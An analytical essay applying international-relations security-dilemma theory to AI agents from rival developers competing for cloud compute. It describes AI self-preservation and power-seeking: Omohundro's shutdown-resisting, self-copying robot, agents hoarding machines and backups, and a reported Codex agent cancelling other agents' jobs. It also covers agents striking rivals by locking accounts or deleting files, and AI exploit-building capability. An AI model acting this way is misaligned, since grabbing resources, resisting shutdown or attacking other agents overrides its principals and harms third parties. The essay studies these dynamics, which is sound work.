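# How AI agents from different developers could show that their intentions are defensive

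## Why one agent's self-protection looks like a threat to another

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Agents from different firms now work on the same networks and rent the same machines. One agent may take precautions, such as keeping backups or spare computing power, that other agents read as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call the same problem among states the security dilemma and have studied it since 1950. Researchers have hardly studied how one AI agent could reassure another, so we start with theory about governments, only some of which fits software well.

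Suppose two agents from rival firms, A and B, rent machines in the same commercial cloud. A plans deliveries for a wholesaler, and B runs simulations for a drug company. A begins to hold more machines than its work needs and copies its files and settings to storage in another region. It does this because it once lost two days' work in an outage and because free machines run short at the end of each month. B can tell that fewer machines are free and that A has taken many of them, but not why. A reserve big enough to keep A running through an outage may also be big enough to leave B without the machines it needs, and the backups would let A survive any retaliation by B.

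### Agents, principals and independent development

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines artificial agents roughly as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behave in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A large language model is not much of an agent by itself. It becomes one inside a larger system, where a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back. A and B are both "language agents" of this kind. Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also stress that agents can interact with digital services, physical infrastructure and other agents for long periods without human intervention.

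An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A's principal is the wholesaler, and its developer is the firm that trained it. The wholesaler can change what A does by giving it new instructions, and the developer can do so by retraining the model, but B doesn't see either happen.

The firms behind A and B developed them independently and share no training data, code or test results. A and B therefore cannot guess at each other's dispositions from their own, as two copies of one model might. Their developers' safety tests do not provide this information either, because most safety evaluation takes place inside a single laboratory. The SIPRI essay found no framework that requires or even enables laboratories to test how their agents behave together.

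### Why an agent with almost any goal might protect itself

A could start hoarding machines even if nobody built a survival instinct into it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes the classic argument for this. It holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own scoring. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. On Omohundro's account, a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

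*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, applies the argument to present-day software. An agent ends if its computing power is cut off, much as a person dies without food. Unlike a person, it can turn any extra directly into more work by running more copies of itself, taking more reasoning steps and using more memory. The argument assumes only that the agent recognises it will not reach its goals without resources.

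Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals make the same intermediate goals useful, and philosophers dispute how much it predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power. Defenders of instrumental convergence tend to treat these as one claim, but the second does not follow from the first for agents with more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter to him. The catastrophic version of the argument also requires agents to pursue power on a scale that would disempower humanity, which does not follow from ordinary pursuit of power.

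Thorstad also offers some weak evidence that language models have scruples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused on moral grounds when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. But an answer in a chat is a poor guide to what an agent does when it has access to machines and credentials.

Two formal treatments take intermediate positions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes that an agent's desires are random and finds that a rational agent still leans towards options that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power,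 which A, with its rented machines, does not have.

The weak version is enough for A and B, because A need only want to avoid losing two days' work again. Gallow's finding covers that case fairly directly, since making a backup leaves less to chance, and Thorstad grants that most people want to be paid. Thorstad's objection even makes the problem more acute. If agents can have scruples, many of them will not want to attack anyone, and a rival that attacks one of those out of fear has made an avoidable mistake.

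### What B can infer from the reserve

B is trying to work out A's type, defensive or expansionist. A *defensive* agent wants to keep what it has and prefers mutual restraint to a successful attack, while an *expansionist* agent would rather exploit the other's restraint than return it. B's *trust*, t, is the probability it assigns to A being defensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B starts with trust of 0.6. Half of all defensive agents in such a cloud would build a reserve like A's, and nine in ten expansionist agents would. When B notices the reserve, Bayes' rule gives

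t = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45.

If nine in ten defensive agents also built reserves, the same observation would leave trust at 0.6. A precaution reduces trust only to the extent that expansionist agents take it more often than defensive ones. Instrumental convergence explains why even a harmless agent hoards machines, so hoarding is weak evidence of bad intent.

That does little to reassure B, because the reserve also increases what A could do if B has guessed wrong. The size of the increase depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of spending on defence.

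### The security dilemma

Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He describes groups that live alongside each other with no higher organisation over them. Each worries that the others will attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to escape theirs. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. None of them ever feels entirely safe, and, in Herz's words, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Agents in a commercial cloud have owners, a provider and courts above them, so their situation is milder than the one Herz described, at least where those authorities can see what is going on and act in time.

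A simple game can model this logic exactly. Each agent chooses once whether to hold back or strike, without seeing the other's choice. Striking means doing anything that disables the other agent or takes its resources, such as cancelling its jobs, locking it out of its accounts or seizing its machines. The payoffs come from a laboratory experiment on trust and range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
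|---|---|---|
| **Defensive agent** holds back | 1 | 0 |
| **Defensive agent** strikes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Expansionist agent** holds back | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Expansionist agent** strikes | 1 | 1/3 |

The two types differ only in how they rank the outcomes when the other side holds back. The defensive agent ranks peace first, while the expansionist agent prefers a successful attack. Both would rather fight back than be attacked without responding.

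Let p be the probability that the other agent holds back. For a defensive agent, holding back is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. Striking is worth (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), or 1/3 + p/3. Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/3 + p/3, that is, when p ≥ 1/2.

A defensive agent holds back only if it thinks the probability p that the other agent will hold back is at least one half. The threshold is one half because striking a rival that holds back and holding back against one that strikes each lower the agent's payoff by 1/3. Different payoffs would move the threshold. An expansionist agent has no threshold, because its payoff from striking is 1/3 higher than its payoff from holding back, whatever p is.

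Two agents that each know the other is defensive can still end up fighting. If each expects the other to hold back, both hold back and get a payoff of 1. If each expects a strike, both strike and get 1/3, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same pair of outcomes, one peaceful and one violent, in a standoff between human authorities and a highly capable AI. It also describes a feedback effect, in which the AI has more reason to fight if it expects humans to move against it soon.

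When agents' types are hidden, p can be no higher than B's trust, t. Expansionist agents always strike, so even if every defensive agent holds back, the probability that B meets restraint is only t. Before B noticed A's reserve of backups and spare machines, its trust was 0.6, high enough to leave A alone. Noticing the reserve lowered B's trust to 0.45, so B struck and caused the kind of disruption that A had bought the reserve to survive.

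A strike between agents can be a small, ordinary act. In June 2026 a researcher posted that an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled two other agents' jobs because the jobs were using shared GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. This is one person's account, and all three agents had the same developer and owner, so it doesn't show independently developed agents failing to trust each other. The reported reason was also competition for processors, not alarm at what the other agents might do next.

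Competition of that kind can cause trouble even when no agent suspects another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly and separately decide whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depended on the ratio of capacity to agents. In a crowded cloud, B will sometimes lose machines to an agent that has given B no thought, and B may find it hard to distinguish this from the start of an attack.

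### How fear spreads

Trust of 0.6 looks comfortable against a threshold of one half. If all defensive agents hold back, B expects 0.6 from holding back and about 0.53 from striking. But suppose that a fifth of defensive agents are nervous. Perhaps their monitoring software raises too many alarms, or their principals have told them to take no chances. These agents strike whatever the odds. The chance that A holds back is now

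0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

B's expected payoff is 0.48 if it holds back and 0.49 if it strikes, so B strikes, even though it is neither expansionist nor nervous. The difference of only about 0.01 leads every other calm defensive agent with the same information to strike too, and they all end up with 1/3.

In general, restraint lasts only while the share of defensive agents that are nervous is at most 1 − 1/(2t), where t is the level of trust. This limit is one in six at a trust of 0.6, one in three at 0.75, and four in nine at 0.9. Even with complete trust, when all the agents are defensive and know it, restraint collapses once more than half of them are nervous.

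The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side came to fear the other's fear. A chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) covers the problem more fully. It opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would be glad to leave, and the householder would be glad to let him, but either may shoot because he fears that the other will shoot out of the same fear.

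Schelling's model gives each player 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Each player also has a fixed, publicly known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, miscalculation or accident. When that probability is 0.2 on both sides, choosing restraint is worth 0.64 and choosing attack 0.4, so both hold back despite the risk. At 0.8 on both sides, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point is 0.5, as it was for A and B, because the two mistakes again reduce the payoff by equal amounts.

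Schelling was surprised to find no multiplier effect, in which each round of "he thinks I think" raises the chance of attack. Between players who calculate, that chance either stays at its base rate or jumps to certainty, because both can see at once whether the base rate alone is enough to make someone shoot. The collapse from 0.48 is such a jump. The other agents are unaffected until more than one agent in six is nervous, and then they all strike.

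A gradual spiral needs something more, and Schelling found several sources for it:

- **Nervousness.** If each man's likelihood of shooting rises with how frightened he is, and his fright rises with the other's, the two can wind each other up by degrees.
- **Divided decision-makers.** A group that votes, and whose members have different thresholds, can become more likely to attack as the danger rises, even if each member is decisive.
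- **False alarms.** A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A side that feels more endangered will demand less evidence before it retaliates, and so will retaliate more often against seagulls. The other side then really is in more danger, and adjusts its own system in the same direction.

AI agents also differ in how much an attack would harm them, so some need more assurance than others before they will hold back. Suppose that eight in ten agents in a cloud are defensive, and that these fall into five equal groups. The most exposed group will hold back only if there is at least a 0.9 chance that another agent will do the same. The other groups need 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. Since only the defensive agents might hold back, the chance is at most 0.8, so the first group strikes. That lowers the chance to 0.64, which is too low for the second group, and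 the other three groups strike in turn as it falls to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16. In the end no agent holds back, even though three of the five groups would have done so at any chance of 0.6 or higher. Agents quick enough to foresee this sequence would strike immediately.

False alarms seem the most realistic route for A and B. Agents that guard systems depend on detectors of unusual traffic, logins and purchases, and someone has to set their sensitivity. If B lowers its alarm threshold after noticing A's reserve, a routine test of A's backups may set off B's countermeasures. The SIPRI essay describes a similar scenario between the cyber agents of two states. The defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence, the attacking agent learns to attack harder, and without human oversight the two escalate. The essay reports no actual case of this.

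Schelling made the counterintuitive point that a player can gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed, provided the other player can see that it has done so. It can even gain by paying to improve the other's alarm system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can do business only when both have one.

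### Why the two agents cannot simply agree

Both agents would lose a lot of work in a fight, and probably get into trouble with their principals. Some division of the free machines must therefore leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states don't find such a bargain and stick to it, and complained that most theories of war never explain this. The security dilemma by itself shows how one state's arms frighten another, but not what stops the two from striking a bargain that avoids the losses of war. Fearon was also sceptical about the pure stag hunt, in which neither side would attack unless it expected an attack, because two states with only that problem could solve it by talking.

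A and B could too, if each were sure that the other was defensive. At trust of 0.6, talk helps much less, because an expansionist A would give the same assurances as a defensive A. It gets 1 if B believes them and 1/3 if B does not.

Fearon's own answer consists of two mechanisms. (A third, disputes over things that cannot be divided, is logically possible but less convincing, because side-payments can usually make up the difference.)

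The first mechanism is private information together with a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Agents can face the same problem. A might discourage an attack by showing B how well it has protected its backups, but that would also show B where they are.

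The second mechanism is the inability to commit, which applies even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be killed before the next one.

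For states, the size of the problem depends on how much it helps to strike first. Count the whole prize as 1. Let A win with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if B does, and let a fight cost the two sides c_A and c_B. A peaceful division that neither wants to break exists only if

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B.

Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it struck first and 40% of the time if B did. If a fight would do each side damage equal to 0.2 of what is at stake, A will accept any share above 0.5 and B will accept any division that gives A less than 0.6, so they can make a deal. If the damage is only 0.1, A will demand more than 0.6 and B will concede less than 0.5, so no deal is possible. Fearon doubted that real first-strike advantages often rule out a deal entirely, even in July 1914. He thought they were more likely to reduce the room for agreement and make other problems worse.

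Commitment also fails when one side is growing stronger. The rising side would like to promise that it will not use its future strength to demand more, but once it has the strength nothing holds it to the promise. The declining side may then attack early. It need not expect an attack itself; what it fears is the peace that it will have to accept later. In Fearon's model, if the rising side's chance of winning a war goes from p₁ now to p₂ from the next period on, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, the declining side attacks when

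δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough, unless the declining side's losses from war would be more than four times what the whole prize is worth in one period. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing power, though Fearon judges that it did not cause the war by itself.

Proof beyond doubt that A's intentions are defensive today would address only part of B's fear about A's reserve. B could still have reason to act before the reserve grew, because a stronger or retrained A could demand better terms next year.

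The usual remedy, a compromise over the thing in dispute, is difficult here because computing power is both what the agents want and what they would fight with. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Similarly, if B gives up machines to keep the peace, A can use them to press for more. The agent that is growing stronger could instead give up machines. In Fearon's model, a rising state may gain by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did this under the name of "compensation", and machines in a cloud are much easier to hand over than provinces.

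## Whether attack beats defence, and whether others can tell them apart

How much B has to fear from A's spare machines depends on how much they would help A in an attack, and on whether B can tell a reserve meant for outages from one meant for attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, made these the two central questions about any security dilemma. If defence is easier than attack, a state can become much safer while making others only slightly less safe. If defensive weapons also differ from offensive ones, it can become safer without making others less safe at all.

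### What it costs to overcome a defence

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the offence-defence balance between states (here called R) as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose R is 3, so overcoming one unit of defence takes three units of attack. A rival with 100 units can then overcome about 33 units of defence, and an agent with slightly more than 33 is safe from it. Those 33 units could overcome a defence of only 11 if the agent attacked, so it threatens hardly anyone by protecting itself. If R is instead 1/2, each unit of attack overcomes two units of defence. The agent then needs slightly more than 200 units to be safe from the same rival, and with those it could overcome a defence of about 400, four times what the rival has.

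More generally, let A have X units and B have Y, and let each be able to use all of them for attack or defence. A is safe if Y ≤ RX, and B is safe if X ≤ RY. Both conditions hold only if

1/R ≤ X/Y ≤ R.

At R = 3, both agents are safe even if one has three times as much as the other. When R is below 1, no division makes both safe, and two equal agents could each overcome the other.

The balance also affects whether a build-up stops. Suppose each agent buys just enough to restore the margin of safety it had before the other's last purchase. If B adds 30 units at R = 3, A responds with 10, B responds with about 3, and the purchases keep shrinking towards zero, for a total of 45 units. At R = 1/2, A needs 60 units to answer B's 30, B needs 120 to answer A's 60, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money.

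### What attack means between software agents

Most of this theory is about armies and territory, but in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) let the balance vary with the attacker's objective, the form of the conflict and the parties involved. On that view, A and B have several balances between them, at least one for each way A could harm B.

Intrusion means getting into B's accounts or machines, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password. Nearly all the evidence on AI and attack is about intrusion. Disabling means cancelling B's jobs, deleting its files or locking it out. It often follows an intrusion, but an agent that shares an account with B may already have the necessary permissions. In that case one command can destroy a day's work, and R is close to zero. Setting permissions sensibly takes almost no effort and raises R a great deal.

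Copying is harder to classify. A could steal a copy of B's data or passwords, and B might not notice, because it would still have the originals. A could also copy itself. This would make A harder to destroy, which is defensive, but it would also give A more workers, which it could use for anything.

The fourth way is to outbid B for computing power, which requires no break-in and is usually legal. In an open auction, B must pay about as much to keep a machine as A must pay to take it, so R is close to 1. If B has reserved the machine for a year, A cannot get it by bidding more until the contract ends. These values are inferred from the terms of sale, not measured, but they suggest that B can change its own R substantially by choosing a different contract.

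States have sometimes raised R by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan without fortified bases. Two agents could do something similar by reserving separate blocks of machines.

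### Striking first and surviving a strike

R leaves out timing. Jervis asked separately whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack first or to absorb the other side's attack. Glaser and Kaufmann treat this first-strike advantage as a distinct concept. The distinction is useful because A might need three units of effort for every unit B spends on defence and still have a strong reason to attack soon. For example, an attack through an unknown software flaw works only until B fixes the flaw.

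Jervis argues that a weapon creates pressure to strike if it is vulnerable before launch. Unprotected missiles and bombers on an airfield create this pressure because their owner may lose them by waiting. A missile that is easy to destroy only after launch does not. Similarly, agent A has a reason to use its access early if B can revoke it at any moment, but A loses nothing by waiting if B can block the access only once A misuses it.

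Hidden reserves can be either reassuring or alarming. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed weapons. But he regards missile submarines as defensive, although they depend on staying hidden, because they can retaliate after an attack but are of little use for destroying the other side's submarines. A hidden backup that only stores files resembles the submarine, while hidden machines ready to run an intrusion are closer to a concealed weapon.

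Backups that survive an attack make it easier for an agent to hold back. In the game between A and B, an agent that held back and was struck got 0, so a defensive agent needed at least an even chance that the other would hold back too. Suppose backups raise that payoff from 0 to 1/6. If p is the chance that the other agent holds back, holding back is now worth p + (1 − p)/6, and striking is still worth 1/3 + p/3. Holding back is at least as good whenever p is 1/3 or more. With trust of 0.45, B struck when it had no backups. The same trust would now be enough for it to hold back, as long as most defensive agents do the same.

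However, Jervis noticed that a state nobody can hurt has less reason to behave well, so its safety may frighten others. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state loses little if others cheat it but a lot if cooperation breaks down altogether. The game shows why. If backups also raise the payoff from 1/3 to 1/2 when both agents strike, the threshold goes back up to one half and the gain in restraint disappears. Backups therefore encourage restraint only if they are worth more to an agent caught unprepared than to one that is also striking.

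That seems likely for ordinary backups, since an agent that plans to strike can prepare in other ways. It is less likely if the threat of retaliation is all that stops A from attacking. During the Cold War, many arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities because a state that could protect its population from retaliation would be freer to attack. If B can deter A only by threatening to delete its files, A's backups work like a city defence. They matter much less if A's owner would punish it for attacking.

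### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe question whether R stays fixed when both budgets double, as assumed so far. A defender who can afford to wall only half a border gains little protection, since the attacker will go round. Doubling the budget closes the gap and more than doubles the protection.

Their model of hacking makes the same point about software. A system has N flaws. The attacker and the defender look for them separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none is left. If the defender finds a flaw, it fixes it. If only the attacker finds it, the flaw becomes a "zero-day", a weakness that the people responsible for the software do not know about. With attacker's effort A and defender's effort D, the expected number of zero-days is

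S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The results below are for ten flaws. R is the attacker's effort divided by the defender's, the inverse of the ratio Garfinkel and Dafoe use.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero-day | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
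| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | – |

When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different software flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker finds fewer that the defender doesn't already know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

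The pattern does not hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce it, though it can also arise without them. Two of these conditions are that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and that full coverage of a point stops attacks there. Missile defence probably never reaches complete coverage, because interceptors can miss and they interfere with each other when there are too many. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty.

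For A and B, intrusion through software flaws may fit the first pattern, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Deception may fit the second. An agent that reads messages from strangers faces an endless variety of misleading text, and it is hard to see how B could guard against all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deceptive attacks such as phishing to future work.

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but two automated tools may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. It also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If agents write new code faster than other agents can check it, the defender may never reach the bottom of the table.

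### What the evidence of 2026 shows about hacking

The best-studied recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic initially limited access to organisations that could use the model to secure their own software. It aimed to increase defenders' effort before attackers could increase theirs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* still urges governments to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk.

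Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful review of the public evidence. It treats finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working way to use the flaw to break in) as separate skills.

The evidence of improvement on exploits is clear. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

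The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching may explain much of the rise, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

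These results fit different rows of the table. Curl seems to be near the bottom, where more searching finds little. The surge at the 21 organisations suggests that most software is much higher up, where extra effort on both sides may still favour the attacker. An agent such as B, which runs both well-tested and hastily written programs, probably has software in both parts of the table.

Better exploit-building helps defenders as well as attackers. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders from chasing false alarms. But Epoch AI expects that if such abilities become widely available, developers will have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

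None of this gives a value for R, because nearly all the benchmarks measure attack. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence. If a model becomes twice as good at building exploits, the amount B must spend to keep it out may or may not change.

### Can the risk of getting caught stop an attacker?

Many people in security expect attack to beat defence, because a defender has to close every gap while an attacker has to find only one. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Software seems to make this worse, since an attacker can choose when to strike, do so from any distance, and reuse a method on thousands of targets. If attack does have the advantage, an agent that waits will eventually lose, so even a defensive agent should strike first.

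Some security specialists counter with the "attacker's dilemma". A serious intrusion takes many steps, and the defender needs to notice only one of them. If each step carries an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance that the defender notices at least one is 34% after four steps, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

Whether that is enough depends on the punishment. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker, and an attacker caught in the act gains nothing and loses 2. If the chance of detection is d, the attack's expected value is (1 − d) − 2d, which becomes negative once d exceeds 1/3. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, four steps are enough. If B discovers the attack only after it has succeeded, the attacker keeps its gain, so the expected value is 1 − 2d. Deterrence then requires d above 1/2, which takes seven steps.

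This can hold off an attacker even when R is low, because it makes an attack less worthwhile without making it harder to break in. It also explains how people live peacefully among neighbours who could easily harm them.

But the calculation is optimistic. The chances of detecting each step are not independent, because one blind spot in B's monitoring may hide all seven. B must also work out who attacked, which is difficult if the attacker used a rented account, and somebody must be able to punish the attacker. Punishment may do little to deter an agent that has copies elsewhere or that its developer is about to replace. A much more capable attacker might finish before anyone responds or move its resources beyond anyone's reach.

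Large attacks are generally easier to notice than small ones, so the risk of detection should do more to deter an attempt to take over a whole cloud than to deter A from quietly cancelling one of B's jobs. But small incidents like that are enough to start a cycle of fear.

### Why nobody can simply look R up

Critics of offence-defence theory say it has no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann defend the theory on both points. Garfinkel and Dafoe think Glaser and Kaufmann's definition is still too narrow, because it treats success as all or nothing, whereas a cyberattack often partly succeeds. They also note that investment can mean money, capability or the welfare given up to pay for it. Which meaning is chosen matters a great deal for A and B, because the same machine may cost A little at the start of the month and B a lot at the end.

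Experts have often misjudged whether attack or defence has the advantage in war. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles favoured defence, but later studies cast doubt on this. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had a great advantage. They built up arms and hurried to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis thinks that if they had known, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

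An agent's beliefs about R can therefore be dangerous even if R itself is high. If B's developers have trained it on a lot of writing about how attackers always win, it may strike because of the same mistaken belief the generals held.

A shift towards attack may also not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As the advantage shifts towards attack, their welfare first falls and then partly recovers, so a middling balance can be worse than one that strongly favours attack. This is a reason not to assume that every small improvement in defence would help AI agents.

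### Four combinations

The example with R assumed that every unit could be used for attack or defence. If A had to choose between them, and B could see the choice, even R = 1/2 would be less frightening. Two hundred units that could attack might overcome 400 of B's, but if A bought 200 units of pure defence, B would have no reason to worry.

*Distinguishability* is how well an observer can tell resources meant for defence from resources meant for attack. Jervis thought that a clear difference would nearly eliminate the security dilemma. With such a difference, states that only want to keep what they have can recognise one another, and they get a warning when another state starts buying weapons for attack. They can also agree to ban those weapons.

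The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted such a difference existed, saying that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis accepts that no simple definition works but thinks many cases are still clear enough. A fort cannot occupy anyone's land, though one on the border can shelter troops who will.

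Putting the two questions together gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but all sides may be able to be safe |
| **Others can tell attack from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, states that only want to keep what they have must buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because of what its leaders believed. A and B would be in this position if they relied on the same general-purpose machines, bought them at auction and ran software full of flaws that neither had found.

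If defence has the advantage but defensive weapons look like offensive ones, a rival learns little from the kind of weapons a state has and more from how many it has. A state can often be safe with fewer arms than its rival, and keeping fewer shows that it cannot attack, at least for now. Jervis considered this situation the most common in history. Agents with reserved machines, good backups and tight permissions would be in it too. B would still not know why A had bought more machines, but it could safely wait to find out.

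When attack has the advantage and is easy to recognise, defensive agents can avoid acquiring the tools for it. They still have to watch each other closely, and if the advantage is large enough, one may strike first rather than risk waiting. If attack is easy to recognise but defence has the advantage, agents are no longer tempted to strike first. Jervis believed that Europe could have been doubly stable in this way in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

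### Why computing power is hard to read

Jervis compared offensive weapons with defensive ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the related question of how easily a state can tell another's military technology from its civilian technology. It considers physical appearance, how each version is made, how its owner deploys it, and how fast the owner could convert one into the other. A warship, for example, differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and materials, and converting one into the other takes time and leaves traces.

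Computing power does badly on nearly all of these. The processor that plans A's deliveries could also search B's software for flaws, and it would come from the same factory for either use. Switching it from one use to the other means loading a different program, which can take seconds. Only deployment helps much, since an attack may produce a different pattern of network traffic from delivery planning.

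Vaynman and Volpe then add *integration*, which is how widely a technology is used across military and civilian life. It affects how much an inspection reveals. Nuclear technology has few uses, though they are hard to tell apart, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. When a technology is widely used and its uses are hard to tell apart, inspections have to be thorough and reveal much more than they need to check. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Among the 24 technologies they studied, arms control had failed for almost every one in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

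Under the theory, A's and B's ordinary cloud machines are in the dead zone too. To be sure what A's spare machines were for, B would need to know what was running on them, and that could reveal the wholesaler's customers and prices. B's owner would have similar objections to revealing its drug research. But A and B don't have to rely only on inspecting each other, as states do, because the cloud provider that owns their machines already knows a lot about what both of them rent.

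### What B could still look at

Even without knowing what a machine is running, B or the provider may be able to learn something from the circumstances of the purchase.

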